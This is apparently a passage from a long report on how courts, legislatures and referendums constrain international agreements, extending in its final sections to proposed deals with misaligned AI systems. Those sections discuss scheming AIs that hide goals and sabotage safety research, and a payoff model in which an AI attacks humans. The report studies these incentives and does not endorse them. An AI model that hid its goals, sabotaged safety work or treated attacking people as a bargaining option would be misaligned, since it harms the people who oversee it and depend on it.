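The court accepted that the president had an implied power to negotiate peace, and that she could discuss constitutional changes with rebels and recommend them to Congress. It contrasted the 2008 memorandum with a 1996 agreement with another Moro group, in which the government promised only to recommend the terms to Congress. The government could keep that promise even if Congress refused, so the rebels bore the risk of a refusal. Under the 2008 memorandum, a refusal would have put the government in breach, an example of involuntary defection.

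Later in August, after the deal collapsed, MILF commanders attacked towns in Mindanao and the army launched an offensive. The fighting drove more than half a million people from their homes before a truce in July 2009. The court's order was only one cause, since guerrillas had already occupied villages in North Cotabato.

The two sides signed a new framework in 2012 and a full agreement in 2014, which left it to Congress to create the new region. Congress shelved a bill to do so after 44 police commandos died in a clash with MILF fighters and others in January 2015. In 2016 the Supreme Court dismissed a new case brought by opponents as premature because Congress had not yet passed the law. Congress passed a law in 2018, and voters in most of the proposed area approved it in early 2019. In 2024 the court upheld the law but removed from the region the province of Sulu, whose voters had rejected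 the law.

The 2008 ruling therefore delayed a settlement by years, though the later agreement had a firmer legal basis. The memorandum might well have failed even without the ruling, because it still needed approval from Congress and in several local votes. Voters sometimes reject peace terms, as Colombians did in 2016.

### *Medellín v. Texas*

Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, the authorities must tell foreigners they arrest that they may contact their consulate. Texas failed to tell José Medellín, a Mexican sentenced to death there for his part in the murder of two teenage girls in Houston. Mexico took the United States to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states. In 2004 the international court found violations in the cases of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and held that they were entitled to a review of their convictions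 and sentences, according to the U.S. Supreme Court (2008).

President George W. Bush ordered the states to comply. Texas refused, pointing out that Medellín had not raised the issue at his trial or on his first appeal. Medellín asked the Supreme Court to overrule Texas and lost six to three, as Oxford University Press' *Medellín v. Texas* recounts.

Nobody disputed that the United States was bound under international law. It had ratified the consular treaty, accepted the international court's jurisdiction over disputes about it, and promised in the UN Charter to comply with the court's judgments. The justices had to decide whether these promises were self-executing, meaning that they operated automatically as domestic law. The majority looked in the wording for signs that the president and the Senate had intended this. Chief Justice John Roberts read the Charter's phrase "undertakes to comply"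 as a promise that the political branches would act later. Only Congress could turn such a promise into domestic law, so Bush's order had no effect on Texas.

Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, relied on the Constitution's statement that treaties are the "supreme Law of the Land" and bind the judges in every state. He also thought it futile to search a treaty's text for how it takes effect in domestic law. A treaty among many countries has to suit legal systems that handle treaties very differently, so its drafters have little reason to specify this for any one of them. This is a strong objection to the majority's test. However, the test protects the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties but must pass any statute that carries one out.

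Congress did not pass the necessary law, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. In January 2009 the international court held that the United States had breached its obligations again. By then the United States had withdrawn from the protocol that allowed Mexico to sue. State officials could still comply voluntarily, as Oklahoma's governor did in 2004 when he commuted the death sentence of another of the 51.

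### Bound abroad and unable to perform

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, domestic law does not excuse a breach of a treaty. The United States has never ratified that convention, which is separate from the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, but the rule also applies as customary international law. So when an American court decides that Texas need not obey, the United States is still bound by its obligations to Mexico. Mexico can demand a remedy or, if the breach is serious enough, suspend its own obligations, but it cannot make an American judge reopen the case.

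The rule puts the risk of a domestic veto on the country that has the veto. This makes sense, because that country knows its own laws best and could otherwise escape any treaty by passing a statute against it.

Under a narrow exception in Article 46, a state can treat its consent as invalid if giving that consent broke a domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. The rule must be of "fundamental importance" and the violation must be "manifest", meaning that it would be obvious to any state that followed normal practice and acted in good faith.

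States rarely meet this test. In 2009 a Somali minister signed a memorandum with Kenya about their disputed sea border, and Somalia's parliament voted it down a few months later. Somalia argued that the memorandum had therefore never bound it. In 2017 the International Court of Justice disagreed, because the memorandum took effect on signature under its own terms, the minister had written authority to sign, and Kenya had no reason to think that Somali law required more. A parliament that wants its veto to count abroad should therefore make sure that the agreement's text makes it conditional on ratification.

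Rebel groups have less protection than states. The Philippine court concluded that the memorandum with the MILF would not have been an international agreement even if the government had signed it, although Malaysian and other foreign officials were to sign as witnesses. It relied on a decision by the Special Court for Sierra Leone about the Lomé Accord of 1999, which had promised rebels an amnesty. That court held that the foreign signatories were only "moral guarantors", and that the accord created rights under domestic law alone. A rebel group that loses in the government's courts therefore can't invoke Article 27.

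### Trade deals struck under unlawful tariffs

In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs on almost every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law for national emergencies. According to the American Society of International Law, they included a baseline of 10 percent on all trading partners, up to 25 percent on Canada and Mexico, and up to 145 percent on some Chinese goods. Governments then bargained for relief. In July 2025, after Trump had threatened the European Union with a 30 percent tariff, the two sides reached a deal at Turnberry, Scotland. The EU promised to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods in return for a 15 percent ceiling on most of its exports.

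American importers, including the educational toy seller Learning Resources and the wine importer V.O.S. Selections, challenged the tariffs in court and won in the Supreme Court on 20 February 2026. The court held that the act does not authorize the president to impose tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. The act lets a president "regulate" imports, but the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the majority held that the power to regulate does not necessarily include the power to tax. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs*.

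The Supreme Court removed the legal basis for many of the tariffs that had led other governments to negotiate, including the "reciprocal" tariffs on nearly every trading partner, as the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* (2026) noted. It did not annul any trade deal, but it gave the Europeans reason to regret their concessions. In Putnam's terms, they had accepted a 15 percent tariff because their no-agreement outcome was worse, and the tariffs they had been threatened with were now unlawful.

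Yet within three days the European Union was urging the United States to honour the deal, because new American tariffs had followed the ruling (International Business Times, *EU Pushes Back on US Tariff Moves Following Supreme Court Decision*, 2026). The deal still had value for the Europeans because it also limited tariffs imposed under other laws, such as those on cars, which the ruling did not affect. And a president with several ways of imposing tariffs can still threaten to use the others after losing one. The Europeans seem to have understood this from the start, since they made the deal two months after a lower court had ruled the emergency tariffs illegal.

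By July 2026 the administration was hurrying to replace the tariffs it had lost (ABC News' *Trump administration races to rebuild US tariff wall*, 2026). Analysts expected the tariffs to last, according to AFP's *Trump tariff wall set to stay after Supreme Court blow* (2026). In August the administration pushed through another round, which opponents were challenging in court (Chatham House's *Trump's summer of tariffs means trade uncertainty is here to stay*, 2026). The ruling delayed Trump and took away one very flexible legal tool, but it weakened his bargaining power much less than a reader of the judgment alone would have predicted.

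### Asking the court before ratification

In the European Union, a member state or one of the main EU institutions can ask the Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU's founding treaties. If the court finds that it is not, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the EU changes those treaties. The procedure is meant to prevent a state from being bound internationally by an agreement that its domestic law stops it from carrying out.

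The European Parliament used it against a trade agreement with the Mercosur countries Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay. *The Haunted EU-Mercosur Agreement* (Dimitrakos, 2026) explains that the two sides had negotiated a single treaty, which every EU member state would have to ratify, and that the EU later split it in two. The broad partnership agreement still needs unanimity among the member governments and ratification by all 27 states. The interim trade agreement, which contains most of the trade terms, needs only a qualified majority of governments and the consent of the European Parliament. The split therefore took the veto over trade away from the national parliaments, several of which had passed resolutions against the deal.

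The same court had encouraged this design in an earlier opinion, from 2017, which held that the EU could conclude most of a trade agreement with Singapore without its member states, but needed their participation for parts of the investment chapter. The EU then put trade and investment into separate agreements.

On 21 January 2026 the Parliament voted by 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions, to seek an opinion, as European Parliament's *EU-Mercosur* (2026) records. The resolution itself, European Parliament's *Request for opinion from the Court of Justice* (2026), raises three concerns:

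- The split may be unlawful. The negotiating mandate of 1999 was for a treaty that national parliaments would ratify, and the member governments confirmed in 2018 that the Mercosur agreement would stay in that form.
- A "rebalancing" clause lets one side seek compensation when the other's laws reduce its trade benefits, even if those laws do not break the agreement. Legislators might hold back from environmental or food-safety laws for fear of the bill.
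- The agreement may narrow the EU's freedom to restrict a product before science has fully established the risk.

Some supporters of a referral may not oppose the deal. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The European Parliament halts the EU-MERCOSUR agreement in court* stresses that the request concerns the agreement's legality, not its political and economic merits. But a referral also causes delay, so opponents can vote for one to hold up a deal without having to defeat it. In June 2026, the newspaper Jornal de Brasília reported that the court's approval was not expected before the end of 2027 (*Acordo Mercosul-UE só deve ter chancela de tribunal europeu*).

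In February the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced that it would apply the trade agreement provisionally despite the request, according to White & Case's *EU to provisionally apply EU–Mercosur Interim Trade Agreement pending CJEU opinion* (2026). Provisional application began on 1 May. Poland sued nine days later and asked for a suspension until the court had decided its case. The court's vice-president refused on 29 September because Poland had not shown that serious and irreparable damage was likely, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application* (2026). Mercosur farm products could already enter the EU before the agreement, and EU food-safety rules still applied to them.

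Both the opinion and Poland's main case are still pending. If the court rules against the agreement, the EU will have to undo arrangements that traders have relied on for a year or more, so applying a deal early gives up much of the benefit of asking the court first.

In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice blocked the EU from joining the European Convention on Human Rights on the terms then negotiated. One reason was that the human rights court in Strasbourg could have reviewed EU foreign and security measures that the EU's own court could not. Negotiators spent years on a revised text, and the Court of Justice has scheduled a hearing on it for 7 and 8 December 2026. Butler (2026) argues in *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession* that the court should reject the revised text too, because the EU treaties have not changed on this point. In 2019, however, the court approved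 the investment tribunals in the EU's trade agreement with Canada.

### Why courts usually defer

Judges in many countries are reluctant to interfere in foreign affairs. American courts sometimes dismiss a case because it raises a "political question", one that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. They also dismiss cases brought too early or by people who have suffered no direct injury. When they interpret a treaty, they give "great weight" to the executive's reading. In *Medellín* this favoured Texas, because the executive had always maintained that the treaties created no law that American courts could enforce. The justices deferred to the executive on what the treaties meant, but not on whether the president could order Texas to comply.

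The best-known example of deference involved the same emergency law as the tariffs. In January 1981 the United States obtained the release of 52 hostages held in Iran, partly by agreeing to unfreeze Iranian assets and to move American companies' claims against Iran from US courts to an international tribunal. An engineering company, Dames & Moore, sued because it would lose its hold on Iranian property. The Supreme Court upheld the agreement that July, less than three weeks before the United States had to transfer the assets. It found that the emergency law authorized the president to transfer the assets, and it upheld moving the claims because Congress had long accepted that presidents settle such disputes.

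Judges have practical reasons to defer to the executive on international agreements. They know less than diplomats about what a deal is worth, and a country whose courts undo a deal loses credibility with partners who have already carried out their side. The main argument against deference is that a legislature's veto means little if the executive can bypass it and no court will intervene. The tariff case suggests American judges become less deferential when a president claims a core power of Congress, such as taxation.

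Courts also differ in how willing they are to hear these disputes. The Philippine judges let several politicians sue without showing a personal injury because the issues were of "transcendental importance". They also ruled on an unsigned document that the government had already abandoned. An American court would probably have dismissed such a case.

Rulings like these are poor evidence of how often courts stop agreements, because they became prominent for being unusual. Governments conclude hundreds of agreements a year that nobody challenges. The US Supreme Court has never struck down a treaty as unconstitutional. In the cases described here, judges rejected an agreement itself only twice, when the Philippine court struck down the memorandum with the MILF and when the EU's court refused the terms for joining the human rights convention. But counting rulings, like counting Senate rejections,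 misses the deals that negotiators rewrote in advance. The 2014 MILF settlement left the decisive step to Congress because of the court's 2008 ruling, and the EU now designs its trade agreements to fit the Singapore opinion.

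## Referendums and experiments on public support for agreements

Some governments hold a referendum on an agreement because the constitution requires it, and others because a leader wants the authority of a public endorsement. Voters have rejected several agreements that most of their legislators supported.

| Vote | Against | Turnout | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Maastricht Treaty, June 1992 | 50.7% | 83% | Exemptions, then approval in a second vote |
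| Norway, EU membership, November 1994 | 52.2% | 89% | Norway stayed out |
| Greek Cypriots, UN reunification plan, April 2004 | 75.8% | 89% | The plan lapsed |
| France, European constitution, May 2005 | 54.7% | 69% | Parliament approved a similar treaty |
| Netherlands, European constitution, June 2005 | 61.5% | 63% | Parliament approved a similar treaty |
| Colombia, peace agreement, October 2016 | 50.2% | 37% | Congress approved a revised text |

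### Denmark and the Maastricht Treaty

The Maastricht Treaty created the European Union and set out a path to a single currency. Denmark's parliament backed it by 130 votes to 25, but the Danish constitution requires a referendum on such a transfer of powers unless five-sixths of all members approve. On 2 June 1992 voters rejected the treaty by about 47,000 votes.

Opponents did not want to lose the national currency, join a common defence, or share control of justice and police matters. Some also feared that EU citizenship would replace Danish citizenship. At a summit in Edinburgh that December, the other governments agreed to exempt Denmark in all four areas. They did not change the treaty's text, so the countries that had already ratified it did not have to ratify it again. On 18 May 1993, 56.7 percent of Danish voters approved the treaty.

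The treaty stayed unchanged for the other eleven members, and Denmark accepted most of it. Danish voters chose to keep their exemption on the currency in 2000 and the one on justice in 2015. They gave up the one on defence only in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### The European constitution

In 2004 the EU's 25 governments signed a treaty to replace the existing ones with a single constitution. All 25 had to ratify it, but French and Dutch voters rejected it in referendums. French opponents on the left feared that it would entrench free-market policies and cost jobs, while others used the vote to punish President Jacques Chirac. Many Dutch opponents thought their country paid too much into the EU and was losing influence in it. The Dutch vote was only advisory, but the government withdrew its ratification bill.

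The governments put most of the same reforms into the Lisbon Treaty, which they signed in December 2007. It kept the new voting rules, a longer-serving president for the leaders' meetings and a stronger foreign policy chief. It dropped the word "constitution" and the references to a flag and an anthem. The French got "free and undistorted competition" removed from the list of the EU's aims, and the Dutch got a somewhat larger role for national parliaments.

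These were modest answers to voters' objections. The bigger change was that the French and Dutch governments sent the Lisbon Treaty to their parliaments instead of holding another referendum. Ireland held a referendum in June 2008, and 53.4 percent of voters rejected the treaty. The other governments then gave assurances on Irish taxation, neutrality and abortion law, and agreed that every country would keep a member of the European Commission. In October 2009, 67.1 percent of Irish voters approved the treaty.

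### Colombia's peace agreement

Colombia's government and the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla group, spent four years negotiating an end to a war that had lasted half a century. They signed their agreement on 26 September 2016. President Juan Manuel Santos was not legally required to hold a referendum but had promised one. Six days after the signing, voters rejected the agreement by about 56,000 votes out of 12.8 million.

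Former president Álvaro Uribe led the opposition. He and his allies objected that guerrillas who confessed to serious crimes would avoid prison, that FARC leaders could hold office, and that their new party would be guaranteed ten seats in Congress. Some religious groups objected to the agreement's language on gender.

The negotiators had a revised agreement by 12 November. It required the FARC to list its assets and hand them over to compensate victims, defined more precisely how the tribunal would restrict offenders' movements, removed foreign judges from the tribunal, and added protection for private property. The guerrillas kept the alternative to prison and the seats in Congress, which they cared about most. Santos did not risk a second referendum. Both houses of Congress approved the text with no votes against it because Uribe's party refused to take part.

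Both sides kept to their ceasefire after the rejection, so the war did not restart, whereas rejection in the Philippines in 2008 had led to renewed fighting. The FARC disarmed the year after the Colombian vote. But the agreement's opponents did not accept the outcome. Their candidate, Iván Duque, won the presidency in 2018 and tried to change the law governing the tribunal, but the lower house and the constitutional court stopped him.

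### Revising a deal or losing it

The size of the defeat does not explain which deals survived. Norwegians rejected EU membership by a narrower margin than the Dutch rejected the proposed EU constitution, yet Norway never joined.

One difference is how much the other side still needed the country that had refused. The Maastricht Treaty could not take effect without Denmark, so the other eleven governments had a strong reason to find out what Danes would accept. The FARC faced a return to war if the peace deal failed. But the EU lost little by admitting Austria, Finland and Sweden without Norway.

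The objections also have to concern something the other side can give up. Denmark could stay out of the single currency without stopping other countries from creating it. Greek Cypriots objected to Turkish troops staying on the island and to limits on refugees' right to return home, both of which were central to what the Turkish side wanted from the plan. Greek Cypriots also had less to lose from rejecting the plan, because their government was due to join the EU a week later whatever they decided. Turkish Cypriots, who would miss out on the benefits of EU membership if the plan failed, approved it with 65 percent of the vote.

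In France, the Netherlands and Colombia, leaders then avoided a second referendum. Nobody knows whether voters would have approved the revised texts, so these cases are weaker evidence than Denmark's that concessions can win over voters who rejected an agreement. Six votes are too few to show which of these conditions matters most.

### What makes a climate agreement popular

A referendum result cannot show which terms voters objected to, because everyone votes on the same text. Researchers can find this out with a conjoint experiment, in which they show people invented agreements whose terms vary at random. In *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, Bechtel and Scheve (2012) described one they ran that summer with 8,500 people, 2,500 in the United States and 2,000 each in Britain, France and Germany. Each person saw four pairs of climate agreements and picked one from each pair.

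| Change in the agreement | Effect on the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Costs rise from 0.5 to 1 percent of national income | −10 points |
| 80 countries take part instead of 20 | +9 points |
| 160 countries take part instead of 20 | +15 points |
| Countries pay according to current emissions, instead of only rich countries paying | +5 to +7 points |
| Violators face a high penalty instead of none | −5 points |

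Cost had the largest effect on public support for an agreement. A cost of 1 percent of national income came to $107 a month for an American household. A small penalty for missing targets made an agreement more popular in France and Germany, but not in Britain or the United States. People also preferred agreements monitored by an independent commission to ones in which governments monitored themselves.

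In the experiment, an agreement in which only rich countries paid was less popular than one that shared costs by current or past emissions, in Europe as well as in the United States. The senators who objected to Kyoto and demanded commitments from developing countries were therefore asking for something that voters in all four countries tended to want.

Bechtel and Scheve also tested why people care how many countries join an agreement. Respondents played a game in which they could give part of a possible gift card to a stranger, who would receive double the amount. Those who gave more when the stranger gave more were almost twice as sensitive to the number of countries. Going from 20 to 160 countries raised support by 20 points among people who already favoured climate cooperation and by 9 among the rest. This suggests people want other countries to join partly for fairness and partly because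 a larger agreement would do more good.

The percentages in the table describe choices between two agreements. Since people had to pick one of each pair, the average agreement won half the time, however little people liked it. *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013) also measured outright approval by having people rate, from 1 to 10, how likely they were to vote for each agreement in a referendum. Jordan (2013) reported in a Stanford summary, *A new approach to making climate treaties work*, that better terms turned majority rejection into majority support in three of the four countries. In the United States, they raised support from 29 to 47 percent, still short of a majority.

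*Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* reports a later experiment, in which researchers asked 2,000 people in each of France, Germany and the United Kingdom about a domestic carbon tax in April 2019. People supported the tax more when other countries adopted it too. Climate pledges can also change which policies people will accept afterwards. In experiments, an ambitious pledge reduced support for strong policies that fell short of it, while a weak pledge made modest policies look good enough.

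### Endorsements

Conjoint experiments leave out the campaign, in which voters hear from leaders they trust or dislike. Denmark's Socialist People's Party opposed Maastricht in 1992, then helped design the exemptions and recommended a yes vote in 1993. Its change of position probably helped the yes side, although most of its own supporters seem to have voted no again. In Colombia, the regional referendum results resembled those of the 2014 presidential election, when Santos had beaten Uribe's candidate. Many voters there were apparently responding to the politicians as much as to the text of the agreement.

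Researchers can isolate this effect by telling some respondents, chosen at random, who supports an agreement. Endorsements tend to change opinions most when people know little about the subject, and when they would normally expect the endorser to object. The second finding fits Kreps and colleagues' argument that a hawk's support for an arms treaty is more informative than a dove's. It also means that a leader can't easily offset a hostile opposition with praise from allies.

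### Ratification in the laboratory

Very few laboratory experiments have tested bargaining under a ratification constraint. A direct test of the Schelling conjecture would have two players divide a sum of money, with a third who can reject their deal. Some groups would know the third player's minimum and others would not. The earlier pie example predicts that in the groups that do not know the minimum, more deals would fail and the home side would get less on average.

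The closest well-studied case is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Most proposers offer 40 to 50 percent, and responders often reject offers below about 20 percent, although accepting any amount would leave them better off. Ratifiers who behave this way would refuse deals that would pass in most of the formal models. A negotiator who answers to them could demand more from a foreign government that understood this, but would fail to reach a deal more often with one that didn't.

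In one experiment inspired by climate negotiations, players bargained for real money over who should pay to prevent a disaster that became more likely the longer they took. The experiment was about fairness between the negotiators and did not include domestic approval. Students risking a few dollars may also behave differently from legislators who answer to a party leader.

### Opinions on rights for AI systems

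Pollsters have asked Americans about legal rights for AI systems. Nobody seems to have asked whether people would approve a bargain with an AI, let it own property, or want a company to keep a promise to it.

The longest survey series comes from the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that promotes moral concern for all beings that can feel. *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought sentient AIs should be treated with respect fell from 75 percent in 2021 to 64 percent in November 2026. Support for welfare standards fell from 59 to 51 percent, and 85 percent wanted AI to be subservient to humans. Gault (2026) reported in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* that 31 percent supported legal rights, down from 38 percent in 2023. Between 2021 and 2026, the share who expected sentient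 machines to harm people rose from 69 to 82 percent.

Other surveys show how much the answer depends on which rights the question mentions. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) told people to assume they were confident that an AI had experiences of its own. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* offered a choice between statements, apparently only to people who had used AI for mental health.

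| Source and date | Sample | Wording | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, November 2026 | 1,344 US adults | "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs" | 69% agreed |
| Verasight, 3–8 September 2025 | 353 US adults | "Which statement is closest to your view?" | Limited rights 38%, no rights 34%, not sure 20%, eventually human-like rights 8% |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, published 2025 | 340 members of the public | AI should "be able to express some civil and political rights" | 36% agreed, 48% disagreed |
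| The same survey | 340 members of the public | AI should "have 'computing rights'" | 49% agreed, 29% disagreed |

Respondents could read "computing rights" in different ways, but the public clearly preferred them to political rights. Support was lower among AI researchers who answered the same questions, with 29 percent favouring political rights and 35 percent favouring computing rights.

Standing, the right to bring a claim in court, is probably the right that matters most for a promise to an AI, because an AI without it could not itself sue a company that broke its word. Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, asked 1,061 US adults about standing and legal personhood for sentient AI and eight other groups, including corporations, animals and people not yet born. Roughly a third would grant them to sentient AI, the lowest share for any group.

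These results are discouraging for efforts to write AI rights into law, but they are weaker evidence about deals. The questions mention nothing that people would get in return, whereas a deal would give them something, such as the truth about a system's hidden goals. The questions also mostly concern AIs that can feel, and a misaligned AI might feel nothing. A person could oppose all rights for AI and still want a company to pay what it had promised, particularly if the money went to a popular cause, though someone else might regard any payment to a dangerous machine as ransom.

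### From a survey answer to a vote

Conjoint experiments predict some real votes well. *International climate adaptation assistance*, a Swiss study of foreign aid, cites validation work in which such experiments closely matched the results of popular votes. The best-known test used Swiss towns where residents voted by secret ballot on individual immigrants' citizenship applications. Survey respondents who read about similar applicants reacted to much the same characteristics as the voters. But those voters had received short descriptions of each applicant, much like the ones in the survey, whereas voters in a national referendum also hear weeks of argument about what the text means.

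Ordinary polls on a whole agreement have a worse record. In Colombia, they led almost everyone to expect a comfortable yes, but pollsters had to guess who would vote, and more than three-fifths of the electorate stayed at home. Broad public support can also have little effect when legislators decide, as with the test ban treaty in 1999.

Polls about AI have further problems. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) put the same questions to two samples of Americans in late 2024. Support for a ban on sentient AI was 66 percent in the more representative sample and 57 percent among people recruited through Prolific, a website many researchers use. The Prolific group had more experience with AI, but neither this nor other measured differences reliably explained the gap. The percentages also leave out people who answered "no opinion", some of whom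 would vote.

Opinions can change quickly once an issue affects people directly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of mostly the same Americans, taken four months apart. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49 percent in February–March 2026 to 61 percent in June–July, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI barely changed, from 65 to 68 percent. A deal with an AI is still an abstract idea to nearly everyone. A real one would involve a named company, a price and an opposition campaign, so today's 31 percent support for legal rights is a poor forecast of how people would vote on such a deal.

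## Which approvals a deal with an AI would need

No government is known to have negotiated a deal with a misaligned AI. Researchers have proposed several kinds of deal, which differ mainly in whether the AI would have to trust a foundation, a few named people or the courts.

### Payment through a foundation

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concerns AIs that hide unintended goals but arrive too early to seize power, meaning that they have no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such an AI can expect a more capable model to replace it, and its successor may not share its goals. It could gain by helping people, for example by demonstrating that it is misaligned, no longer sabotaging safety research and reporting security flaws it has found.

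In return, the company would donate money to a foundation, earmarked for that AI's interests. An AI is not a legal person, so it can't sue a company that breaks a contract. Human trustees would make contracts on its behalf and decide with it how to spend the money, as long as the spending was legal and did not endanger humanity. The AI could spend some of the money once the company had checked some of its work. A third party would hold most of it in escrow until society was stable again and better tools could show whether the AI had really cooperated.

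The AI would then have to trust the foundation more than the company. Redwood Research concedes that the law may not effectively bind trustees to serve an AI, and recommends choosing trustees who care about the task.

Delaying the payment makes the promise worth less. Suppose a new law, a bankruptcy or a change of management has a 5 percent chance of cancelling the payment each year. The chance that the promise survives ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. For an AI that cared only about the average result, the company would have to promise almost 17 million dollars to match 10 million paid today. But a very large offer may be hard to believe.

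### Promises by named people

In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) suggests that the company sign a separate contract with each of several individuals the AI trusts, such as the philosopher Toby Ord and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin. A contract generally needs both sides to owe something, so each person would agree to recommend publicly that AIs work for the company. The company would agree to pay each person if the AI behaved safely and usefully for a fixed term and would spend the money acceptably.

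Each person would also promise the AI to spend the money as it asked. A court would enforce the company's contract with each person, because it is an ordinary contract between humans and a company, but not the person's promise to the AI. Nardo thinks an AI might find this arrangement more believable than rights of its own, since it might doubt that human courts would side with it against humans.

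An AI is more likely to be paid if ten people each owe it a share of the payment than if all ten must approve the whole payment. Suppose each person has an 80 percent chance of keeping the promise, independently of the others. With divided payments, the AI would receive 80 percent of the money on average, and the chance of receiving nothing would be about one in ten million. If all ten had to approve the payment, the chance of receiving it would be only 11 percent.

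Readers who replied to Nardo found weaknesses in the scheme. Mikhail Samin pointed out that an AI would struggle to verify that the company had signed the contracts, because the company controls what the AI sees. Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer, asked what would stop the company from bankrupting one of the individuals or quietly settling with them. Another reader suggested putting the money in escrow at the start, which would reduce that risk but require the company to part with the money sooner.

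### Rights to make contracts, own property and sue

The most ambitious proposal, Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would change the law so that advanced AIs could make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. They think these rights would give a misaligned AI a reason to trade with people instead of attacking them, and their argument doesn't depend on whether an AI can feel anything.

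In their model, humans and an AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. The payoffs are:

| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans hold back** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. Enforceable contracts also let them make many small exchanges, such as computing time for a vaccine, worth 3 to each side per exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 available from a surprise attack.

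Peace is still not guaranteed. If one side expects the other to attack, its best response is to attack too. An AI that expected legislators to repeal its rights might therefore attack while it still could. Salib and Goldstein answer that people would have little reason to repeal rights they also profit from. For the same reason, they doubt that people would keep a promise never to switch an AI off, since people would give something up and get little in return. Their answer depends on people continuing to have something the AI wants to buy.

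A foundation or a group of named individuals could make a deal under existing law. The rights that Salib and Goldstein want would almost certainly need legislation, and some American states have passed laws in the opposite direction.

### State laws against AI personhood

Legal personhood is the capacity to have legal rights and duties. Four states had banned it for AI by September 2026, and legislators had introduced related bills in twelve states since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

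| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Denies personhood to AI, "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Bans legal personhood for AI |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids courts, the legislature and other public bodies to grant or recognize AI personhood |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the word "person" in state law |

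The Idaho wording appears in *Idaho Legislation*, and the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy summarizes Tennessee's law, which received its official number on 28 April.

Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) covers the rights of "a person other than an individual" as well as those of a human being, so a Utah judge could not treat an AI like a corporation either. It also names the legislature among the bodies that may not grant personhood. But a legislature can normally repeal its own statutes, so the ban restricts judges and city councils much more than future state legislators. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, sued to overturn the law. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

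The early bans on AI personhood were mostly about other things. Idaho's sponsors were worried about rights for rivers and animals, and gave AI little thought. Utah's Senate passed its bill 19 to 6 along party lines, over environmentalists' objections, according to KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*. Newer bills are aimed at AI and attract much wider support. Tennessee's passed 93 to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate. Oklahoma's House approved a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, though the state had no ban in force that September. In Kentucky, Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, is proposing a ban that would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

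Supporters of these bans give several reasons. Cody Maynard, a Republican legislator in Oklahoma, said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" (Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). The Ohio sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, appeals to the belief that only humans are made in the image of God, and says AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient". In Tennessee, the sponsors' announcement, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (Tennessee House Republicans, 2026), cited robots appointed as chief executives and chatbots on election ballots. Many legislators also worry that companies will avoid paying for harm by blaming their software.

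That last worry is reasonable, but a law could hold companies responsible without ruling out every legal status for an AI. None of the laws includes an expiry date or a scheduled scientific review. The Regulatory Review suggests that Oklahoma could have required its legislature to renew a ban after ten years.

The lopsided votes suggest that few state legislators would currently grant an AI rights. The votes are weaker evidence about how legislators would vote on a deal. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that the bills met almost no organized opposition. Legislators also gave up nothing by passing them, whereas voting against a deal could mean losing an AI's help with a dangerous problem.

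The laws don't appear to block either workaround. A foundation is a legal person with human trustees, and Nardo's contracts are between a company and humans. AI Frontiers adds that the bans leave open whether AI agents could run a corporation, which would be a legal person even though the agents would not be.

### Who could block or undo three deals

The number of approvals a deal needs depends on who is promising what. The table compares three cases, and the AI would also have to agree in each.

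| Deal | Who must consent | Who could undo it later |
|---|---|---|
| A company promises money to its own model | Senior managers and probably the board; the people who will hold the money | New managers or owners; creditors; those holding the money; a legislature or regulator |
| The US government promises property, computing power or legal protection | Congress and the president for a new law or new money; the president alone for some orders | A later Congress and president; one chamber, by withholding funds; a later president, by revoking an order; courts |
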